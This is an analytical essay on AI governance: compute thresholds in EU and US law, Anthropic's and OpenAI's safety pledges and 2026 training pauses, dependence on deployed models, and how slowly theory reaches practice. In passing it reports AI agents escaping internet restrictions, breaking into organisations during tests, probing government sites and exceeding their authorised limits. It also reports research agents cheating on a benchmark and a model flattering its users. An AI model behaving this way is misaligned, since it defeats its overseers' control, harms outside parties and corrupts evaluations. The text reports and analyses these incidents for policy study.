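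The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is based on the assumption that a model's danger depends mainly on how much computation went into training it. That fits when developers make models more capable by making them larger, but the total excludes computation used for reasoning after release. The threshold would fail completely if Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could train on one gaming card, because a card that carried out 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach it.

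Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The experiments that added recurrent depth used between 0.1% and 3% of that compute. A company could therefore make another developer's open model much harder to monitor by adding recurrent depth, without taking on a provider's duties.

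EU legislators expected the Act's threshold to become outdated. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as unusually dangerous because of its test results or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not unusually dangerous.

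Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code is easier to revise than the Act, which directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage updates to the code as standards emerge.

### Review clauses in state laws

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

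An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the computation threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still uses computation to decide which models it covers, and would be harder to adjust if smaller models did prove as dangerous.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and report every year. Legislators can use these reports as a regular occasion to amend the law, but they are not required to.

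President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold eight months later. Legislators already knew the figure, and nobody had offered them an equally simple measure of danger.

### How open the rules remain

| Rule | Who can change it | How quickly |
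|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | A small group of maintainers | Twice a year |
| NIST's guidance on agents | NIST | Still in preparation |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Several months after a decision |
| Starting dates for EU high-risk duties | Parliament and governments | About eight months in 2025–26 |
| California's threshold | The state legislature | After yearly recommendations |

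None of these rules is locked in, because the people who can change them have either done so recently or have a practical way to do so. It is less clear that they would make a change that only alignment researchers wanted. Google and other large companies wanted to redesign MCP, and companies had complained about the missing European standards. Both revisions helped the businesses that follow the rules.

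MCP's stricter authorization is evidence that rules can also become more demanding. But stolen access tokens harm both the companies that use the protocol and their customers, so these companies bear a large share of the damage, and k is high in the condition kqH > C + D. Companies would have less reason to support a rule that kept models' reasoning readable, because k would be low.

Practice can also become harder to change while the law is still open to amendment. By December 2027, many more employers will have built their hiring around AI systems developed without harmonised standards. European legislators will be as free to amend the Act as they were in 2026, but a strict rule will then cost more people more money. Postponement therefore delays the lock-in date L for the legal text but may bring it forward for the products.

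### What alignment theory has contributed

MCP and NIST's principles draw much more on computer security than on alignment theory. The idea of giving a program only the access it needs dates from the 1970s. Separating what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try is useful even if no one understands the agent's goals, which may be why it was easier to agree on.

The laws draw more on alignment researchers' concerns. A recital in the AI Act, a paragraph explaining its purpose, mentions problems of control related to "alignment with human intent". The code of practice calls for developers to consider loss of control and a model's tendency to deceive. Theorists discussed models deceiving developers to escape monitoring long before anyone could test for it. California requires developers to report such deception if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

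The code's list of possible safety measures goes further. It includes removing training data that might lead a model to misreport its reasoning, new ways of making the chain of thought transparent, and methods that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour with high confidence. These methods closely resemble a theoretical programme that Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, described with other researchers in 2024. They want to combine a mathematical model of the world with a precise definition of safety, then prove that a system meets the definition or calculate an upper limit on the chance that it won't. Nobody can yet do this for a leading language model, and developers may choose other measures from the list.

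Alignment theory has identified dangers for legislators to look for, but it hasn't established which kinds of AI they should allow. Training compute became the legal test because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can compare it with a fixed threshold. Developers can also estimate opaque serial depth before training, and the Commission could add it to its criteria for systemic risk by delegated act, without new legislation. But the Commission would have to choose a limit, and theorists can't yet justify one.

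## Company promises, competition and dependence on deployed AI

Where legislators have set no limits, several AI companies have promised in writing to stop training a model, or to withhold it from the public, if its abilities outgrow their safety measures. A company that keeps such a promise gives alignment theorists more time, and it may consider a different design while it waits. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise, and OpenAI kept a similar one by pausing some of its training for two weeks.

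### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company would need at each level. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research centre GovAI.

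One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic needed filters against dangerous requests and enough security to stop criminals from stealing it. Anthropic promised to pause training any model at least as capable if the security wasn't ready. If even temporary measures failed, it would delete the weights of the model it already had.

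A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without comparable ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version had allowed such a reduction only in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general pledge with narrower ones.

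| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or withdraw the model | No general promise to pause |
| Protection against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Security against theft by states, and probably a written argument that the risks are acceptable | Both recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic itself promises security research, better records, tests and reports |
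| Reports to the public | Summaries of the tests on each released model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably powerful model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its closest competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to try to copy any better safety measure that a rival introduces at a similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

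A company loses the least by waiting in the first two situations, because it can give up part of a long lead and still be in front, and careful rivals are less likely to rush ahead. In terms of the condition for switching, kqH > C + D, Anthropic now promises to wait only when D, the loss from falling behind, is small. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race behaves similarly, taking as many precautions as its lead allows.

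### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

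Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

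This part of Anthropic's explanation supports the claim that people can lose the chance to choose well when theory comes late. A company that pledges to stop at a threshold needs a reliable way to tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic said the science of testing models could not yet provide one, and that its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Better theory could have made the original pledge easier to defend, though it would not have removed the competition.

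Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably, especially because they think its risk reports and published safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the pledge worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

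Critics cared more about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated the honesty but concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

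Anthropic dropped the pledge because it expected competition, before competition had forced it to choose. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". However, it kept the safeguards it had already built, including filters against requests about biological weapons that had taken a long time to develop. Removing those filters would save little and attract criticism. Precautions that a company already uses may therefore survive competition better than promises about precautions it has yet to invent.

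Anthropic has met some of its new, non-binding goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it did so by October, almost three months early. This is encouraging, but meeting the goal did little to reduce Anthropic's lead, so it doesn't show what the company would do when safety requires a long delay.

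### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company told the US financial regulator that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic explained that it based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain.

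Under version 2.2, a model at this level would have needed at least enough security to keep out state attackers. Since February, Anthropic has merely recommended that level of security for the whole industry. The old rule might not have stopped any work in November, because no existing model had clearly reached the threshold, but it would have applied to the models Anthropic expected to build next. So the company withdrew the pledge less than nine months before it might have become very burdensome.

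Anthropic said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it postponed its next large training run. But the people in charge decide when a voluntary pause happens, and outsiders can't hold them to a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, retains an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

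### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's written framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

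On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tried smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models as reasons for urgency.

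Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, at first saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By the end of August, however, Anthropic had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

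OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

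Anthropic's postponement in November was the longest of those with a stated length. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed the start of pretraining for its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

| Start | Company | What stopped | Background | Length |
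|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's abilities | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Break-ins during earlier tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
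| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next leading model | No incident | At least six weeks |

### Delay or a change of course

These pauses are good evidence that leading companies can stop expensive work in the middle of a race, but weaker evidence that they can switch to a different kind of model. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the two-week pause to isolate its training systems, watch them more closely and strengthen alignment training. None of these steps required a new design, and Astra's written reasoning was still much less revealing than its predecessor's.

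Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a stronger step, because OpenAI gave up the immediate income from a model it had already built. But a company can withhold one model and train the next in the same way, so the decision would be a change of course only if it affected how OpenAI builds the successor.

One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to this. Mathur reports that the company now assesses the likely effects of significant new algorithms on safety and monitorability before using them in training. At that stage, a developer could still reject a design such as recurrent depth without wasting much work. Theory that guides choices would also be most useful then, because someone has to judge the new algorithm before there is a finished model to test. Outsiders don't know what result would lead Anthropic to reject an algorithm that made its models more capable.

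A company's lead limits how long it can delay on its own. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half the lead. The experiments on recurrent depth suggest that a developer could convert a finished model within weeks, so such a pause would be long enough for that kind of redesign, but not for a new paradigm that took two years to develop.

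The pauses so far have given theorists very little extra time. A project that needs five years gains about 2% more time from a six-week delay. It would gain much more if companies used even short pauses to keep another design in working order, in line with Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct.

### Agreements to slow down together

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

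On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Each company therefore has much less assurance that its rivals will also bear the cost of complying than companies had under the Montreal Protocol.

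In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would go further by requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The laws would also limit how fast AI systems improve their successors and control the pace of development more generally. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block training as well as releases. Such a law could reduce D for every American company, but it would not reduce the fear of falling behind China.

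Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also thinks competition can encourage safety. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for measures that recruits can easily see, such as access for evaluators, but it will probably work less well for a costly choice of architecture that the company keeps secret.

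Anthropic's critics doubt that its conduct matches these essays. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin's reasons for doubt included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on faster AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and a draft federal law that would have overridden parts of state laws. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and its dispute with the US defence department.

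Both lists can be accurate. They suggest that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety up to a limit, but don't show what that limit is. The company's share sale in November, which valued it at about $1.7 trillion, may have changed the limit. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worries that public investors will press Anthropic harder to protect its lead, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Anthropic postponed a training run that same month, which is some evidence against this, but shareholders have hardly had time to react.

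### Withdrawing and replacing deployed models

Customers could also prevent a change of design if they came to depend on the existing one. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users liked for its warm manner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

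The protest therefore delayed the change by about six months. OpenAI had little reason to give in permanently once most users had moved to newer models. But the episode suggests that the people most attached to a model's behaviour may be the most resistant to correcting it. Critics had often complained that GPT-4o flattered its users, and a warm manner can be hard to separate from flattery.

A supplier can also cut off a customer's access. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the date, 76 days later. Cursor already let programmers choose between models from several companies, so its customers had alternatives. The same notice would have been much more disruptive for a business that had built its product around a single model.

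Businesses change AI models often but change suppliers less often. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, 66% of businesses had moved to a newer model from the same supplier within the past year, 11% had switched suppliers, and 23% had done neither. Those that kept their supplier may have stayed because they were satisfied rather than because switching is difficult.

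### The Bun port and the cost of rewriting software

AI may itself make switching cheaper, because much of the cost comes from rewriting and testing software. For example, programmers used AI to help port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. The programmers ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, while a team working by hand would probably need many months to do the same job.

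If AI can do this reliably, some old forms of lock-in will weaken. A company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips could more easily move it to a competitor's chips, which would lower C in the condition for switching.

But porting software is an unusually suitable task for AI, because the old program already does what the new one should do, and programmers can run the same tests on both to find mistakes. Nobody has a comparable set of tests for whether a new kind of AI pursues the goals people intend. AI could therefore make it much cheaper to connect a new model to existing software without making it much easier to decide whether the model is safe.

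Speed can also hide later problems, since programmers have to maintain the new code and may understand it less well than code they wrote themselves. The port doesn't reduce D either. If every company can rewrite its software quickly, a company that pauses to do so may still fall behind.

### Dependence on a supplier, a paradigm and AI itself

The accounting firm KPMG has made Anthropic's Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. If KPMG switched to a model from OpenAI or Google, it would have to retest its software and retrain some staff, but it would still be using a large language model. Cursor's customers are in a similar position. Switching providers may matter a lot to these companies, but it doesn't affect whether theorists can still influence the kind of AI that developers build.

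Dependence on a paradigm affects lock-in, but customers may cause less of that dependence than they seem to. Most of them send text to a model and receive text or actions in return. If a new kind of AI could accept the same requests and do the work equally well, customers could switch to it almost as easily as to a rival's language model. OpenAI reportedly changed Astra's architecture without requiring customers to rebuild their products. Developers would bear most of the burden of changing paradigms, because they would have to replace their training methods, expertise and perhaps their chips.

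Customers would resist switching more if the safer kind of AI were slower, more expensive or less capable, or if it refused work that the old kind accepted. They would then be staying with the old paradigm because of the benefit they get from it, and a subsidy or a rule that applied to every supplier could still change their decision.

Dependence on AI in general is harder to escape than dependence on one supplier. Suppose an insurer uses AI to process 10,000 claims a day, each of which would take a clerk 15 minutes. Changing suppliers might take a few weeks of testing. Doing without AI would mean hiring about 310 full-time clerks, and the insurer may have dismissed the people who knew how to do the job. If thousands of businesses were in this position, a government would find it very hard to order a long shutdown, even if it had good reason to think current models were dangerous.

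A pause in developing new models doesn't require such a shutdown, because customers can keep using the old ones. This is one reason the pauses of 2026 were possible. The problem would be much greater if the danger came from models already in use, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of AI spread through the economy.

AI developers are becoming dependent in the same way. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Claude is also helping write secure replacements for software that Anthropic used to get from others. If a company's AI systems double the speed of its research, a redesign that takes three months with their help would take six without it. A company that distrusted its current model would have to accept the slower redesign or let that model help build its own replacement.

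## How long theoretical research takes to reach practice

Theorists could also miss the deadline, R + a < L, because theory is slow. The result (R) may come late, and the adoption lag (a) may add years. The table gives dates for three ideas from computer science that reached millions of people.

| Theory | First result | First working system | Routine use | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice cryptography | 1996, or 2005 for the problem behind today's main standard | Late 1990s, commercial software for a scheme called NTRU | 2024, when the Chrome browser turned it on by default; still spreading | 28 years, or 19 |
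| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008, a map of American commuting | 2014 to 2021, in Chrome, Apple devices and the US census | 8 to 15 years |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2017, simulated robots | 2022, OpenAI's language models | 5 years |

### Lattice cryptography

Two computers must agree on a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. The usual methods depend on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later if one is built.

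Lattice cryptography uses problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. One, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is to solve equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and counting goes from 16 back to 0, much as a clock goes from 12 back to 1. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which becomes 7, but the published equation gives 8. If the equations were exact, anyone could find the secret numbers with school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, even a quantum computer would apparently take far too long.

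Researchers proposed the first lattice-based cryptographic schemes in 1996, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The inventors of one of them, NTRU, were selling software for it within a few years, but twenty years passed before Google tested a lattice scheme in Chrome in 2016. That year, NIST opened a public competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It chose four of the 82 entries in 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024. The official notice, *NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* (2024), described them as ready for immediate use.

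Old equipment caused much of the delay after 2016. Lattice keys are so large that the first message of a connection no longer fits in one network packet. Internet standards had always allowed a longer message, but some equipment was built to handle only a single packet and broke the connection. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would probably have introduced the new encryption five years earlier without this problem.

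Some early adopters also made a poor choice hard to avoid. Almost everyone agreed that private keys for the new digital signatures were best stored as 32-byte seeds. But a few companies had already created keys without keeping the seeds, so engineers allowed three formats. This decision and one other took almost a year.

By June 2026, more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network used the new encryption, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). The new signatures, which prove who is at the other end of a connection, had barely begun to spread, because browsers, servers and certificate companies all have to support them. A US executive order requires federal agencies to replace the signatures on their most sensitive systems by the end of 2031, 35 years after the first lattice schemes.

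The deadline may also be closer than people thought. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that AI developers had privately told the US National Security Agency of discoveries that affect the cryptography now in use. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to complete their most important changes by 1 January 2031. Organisations can start now because the replacement already exists. Some of the other replacements predate the threat, and cryptographers invented the first of them in the 1970s for different reasons.

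### Differential privacy

A statistics office wants to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone's answers. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined exactly what this would mean. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a method that adds random noise to its results. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

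Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the results look much the same whatever that person's record contains, so nobody can learn much about them.

An old survey technique shows how this works. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" 75% of the time, while someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The office can still estimate the total. If 40% of people say "yes", the true share is about 30%.

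The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for a map of commuting in 2008. Google began collecting some Chrome statistics with it in 2014, Apple followed in 2016, and the bureau applied it to the 2020 census. One obstacle was that the noise it adds makes results less accurate, particularly for small groups. Another was that the theory doesn't determine which value of the privacy parameter ε to choose.

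In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues calculated that Apple's differential privacy system allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day. At that value, e^ε is almost nine million, so the formula guarantees very little privacy. Apple disputed their analysis. Developers could likewise adopt an alignment theory's method with a setting that gives hardly any protection.

### Learning from human preferences

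The fastest of the three ideas came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI agent and asked which was better. A separate model learned to give each clip a score. If clips A and B score r_A and r_B, the model expects a person to prefer A with probability

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%. The agent then trains to get high scores. A simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula.

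OpenAI researchers began trying the method on language models in 2019. In January 2022 the company made models trained this way the default it offered programmers, and in November it released ChatGPT. In its tests, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback to answers from a model with 175 billion parameters that lacked this training. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to adopt the method, and its customers didn't have to change anything.

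This is also the least theoretical of the three cases. The formula for preferences dates from 1952, and the researchers had a working system when they published. Their method improves an existing kind of AI, so it shows that theory for a fixed design can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence about theory meant to guide the choice of design.

### Theories that never reach practice

The table includes only successes, which makes theory look more reliable than it is. NIST initially chose four schemes from its competition, 5% of the entries. Google and Cloudflare tested the SIKE scheme in 2018, and researchers broke it completely in 2022. In a later competition, researchers broke ten of the 40 signature schemes within about seven months.

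Suppose that, of ten theories published in the same year, five never reach routine use and the others take 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years. The chance of adoption within 15 years is 30%, but a table of only the successes would give 60%.

One example from alignment theory is logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, published it in 2016. The algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems, and ten years later no company is known to use it in a commercial model.

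The table also starts when a result exists, so it measures a but not the wait for R. That wait is still going on for a theory of which kinds of AI are safe to build.

### The 2015 objection to gradient descent

Theorists have sometimes objected to a design early and still failed to change it. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recalls a dispute from 2015. People starting AI companies argued that nobody could solve alignment without advanced AI to study. MIRI replied that there was already plenty of research to do and that it did not think gradient descent was a promising way to make a friendly superintelligence. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors, is the usual way to train one.

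This account was given a decade later by people with an interest in having been right. It fits MIRI's research at the time, which was mostly about logic and decision theory. But in 2016 the institute also began a programme on aligning machine-learning systems, so it had not dismissed them completely.

More time for theory probably wouldn't have made a difference on its own, because a developer who accepted MIRI's whole argument would still have had nothing to build except neural networks. By 2015 neural networks had been improving rapidly for three years, and MIRI had no other method that could even recognise what was in a photograph. Its supplement rejects the hand-written rules of early AI and mentions "other options" without describing one.

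A more specific theory might have had some effect. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs described a chemical process that other scientists could test, and companies could develop substitutes for CFCs. The 2025 warning about readable reasoning also identified a specific architectural change, which OpenAI says it limited in Astra. An equally precise account of how gradient descent produces unintended goals, with a test developers could run on their own models, might have led some of them to fund research into alternatives, though nobody can know whether that research would have succeeded.

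The episode therefore weakens the premise that people would have chosen better if theory had been ready in time. MIRI objected early enough, but didn't offer a demonstration or a replacement.

### Nesov's case for unfinished theory

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that slow research is worthwhile even if powerful AI is close, because AI systems might finish theories that people can't finish in time. Someone will have to tell those systems what to work on, and can direct them only to ideas that people have already described clearly. Even a hopelessly incomplete research programme can serve as instructions. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters.

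His argument does not depend on long timelines being likely. He applies it particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, which might take decades to become practical. But as with other work left until crunch time, the finished theory may come after the lock-in date.

A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. That number is a guess. If it is right, a project worth twenty times as much as the alternatives under long timelines would still be worth twice as much under short ones, but a project only as good as the alternatives under long timelines would be a poor use of time.

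His two main reasons were that deep theory takes time away from testing current models and working on government policy, and that passing on a wrong theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems' work. He also suspected theorists of looking for reasons to continue what they already do.

Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, doubted that companies' AI agents would work on ideas the companies' leaders don't respect. If he is right, theorists need to win credibility now. The researcher John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter less, because outsiders can pay to use models almost as good as the best and direct them as they like. Others answered that companies may keep their strongest models and most of the computing power for themselves. OpenAI ended Cursor's access, which shows that a supplier can refuse a customer, although other companies were still willing to sell.

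One commenter concluded from the argument that if AI help is coming soon, theorists should concentrate on ways to check whether an approach is correct, and on finding out early whether it could ever work. This would also reduce the danger of passing on a mistake.

### Manheim's defence of mathematical work

Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, has since said there is too little time for it to have much effect. David Manheim, who studies AI risk, thinks that conclusion is premature. He strongly agreed with Nesov and added that superintelligence could be a long way off even if the first general AI arrives soon.

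Manheim expects the first general AI systems to need different solutions from AI that is far more capable than people. Companies and governments might keep the first systems under control with human oversight and limits on their use. In his optimistic case, this works for a decade or two but fails once the more capable AI arrives. Mathematicians could use that time to work on alignment theory. But the design of AI might be locked in by the end of that period, so his argument best supports work on theory that applies to any capable agent.

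He also points out that many experiments on current models investigate problems that theorists identified years before. Experimenters can therefore use an unfinished theory to decide what to look for.

The objection that theoretical research wastes researchers' time is weaker if they couldn't easily do other work. Manheim says that people suited to mathematical research are often not the best suited to machine learning, and that mathematics needs hardly any computing power. His claim that the work is unlikely to speed up AI is more doubtful. One commenter, who had kept several ideas private for over a year, replied that theories of planning and decision-making can also help people build more capable systems.

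Manheim has been less hopeful than Nesov about what AI can contribute. In an earlier discussion, he said he did not expect general AI to help mathematical safety research more than it helped research on making AI more powerful. If it speeds up both equally, theorists work faster but have less time.

### Automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could already do some alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents a version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgements. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80% and the agents' model gets 75%, their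 score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-size commercial model, it made no measurable difference. The agents also found ways to cheat, such as exploiting the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem was often right.

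In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents could try each method on a small model for about half an hour and keep improving their scores. Chen et al. also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

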